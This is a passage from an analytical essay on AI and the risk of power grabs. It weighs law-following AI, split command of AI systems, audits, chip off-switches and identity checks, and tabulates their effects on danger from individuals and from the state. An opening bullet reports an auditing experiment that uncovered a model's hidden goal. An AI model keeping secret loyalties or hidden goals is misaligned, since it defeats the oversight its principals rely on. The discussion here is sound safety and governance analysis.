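- AI systems should alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup.
- Auditors should look for secret loyalties. In one experiment, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden goal, while a team that could only ask it questions did not.

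The ban on firing at citizens, which Forethought tentatively proposes, would preserve the conditions that helped in Leipzig. It would not have protected Tokyo, because it allows the same weapons to be used abroad. Splitting command would require a ruler to get everyone's consent, the favourable case in the calculation about suppliers.

More holders also give thieves more places to steal a dangerous model from. If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 23 per cent with five holders and 64 per cent with twenty. The holders might also race one another and neglect safety. Forethought strongly opposes leaving a dangerous capability with one holder, but wants to limit access to trusted bodies, such as auditors and different branches of government.

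Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that other powerful people would defend some of them and that many leaders would seize power only if given an easy chance. This argument is weakest in an emergency, when legislators themselves may lift the safeguards, as Congress did with census confidentiality in 1942.

Even so, shared control with law-following AI fits the record best of the four. It is the only one designed to preserve both people who can refuse and institutions that can act on what they learn, but it can't create those institutions in a country that lacks them.

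### Measures that lower both risks

Measures against private misuse of AI often give the state new information or a new power to shut systems off. If chips need regular permission to keep working, whoever grants the permission could disable a newspaper's computers. Identity checks could create a record of who asked an AI about what. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the government to help companies vet recruits and to share warnings about dismissed employees who pose a security risk. That could catch thieves, but it could also keep out a future whistleblower like Snowden. Bostrom's Panopticon is the extreme case, because it would prevent misuse by monitoring everyone.

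The effect depends on whether a measure watches people or protects against a weapon, and on whether it binds officials too.

| Measure | Danger from individuals | Danger from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders for known pathogens | Lower | Little change, if companies keep no wider files on customers |
| Protective equipment and repaired software in waterworks and power grids | Lower, because attacks do less damage | Little change |
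| Not publishing models with expert virology skills | Lower | Little change, if other models stay open |
| Identity checks on every AI user | Lower | Higher, unless a court controls access to the records |
| A government off-switch in every chip | Lower | Higher |
| Law-following AI for private users and officials | Lower | Lower, where the law protects people |
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Slightly lower | Lower |

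O'Keefe and colleagues give a further reason to apply the same rule to private AI. If the police could trust citizens' AI agents to obey the law, they would have less cause to search or monitor the owners, and so fewer chances to abuse what they found. This benefit depends on models that will break the law being hard to obtain, which is another reason not to publish the most dangerous ones.

Applying the rule to officials will be harder. If a law-following requirement had the same national security exemption as the EU's AI Act, it would not cover the AI most able to help a ruler seize power.
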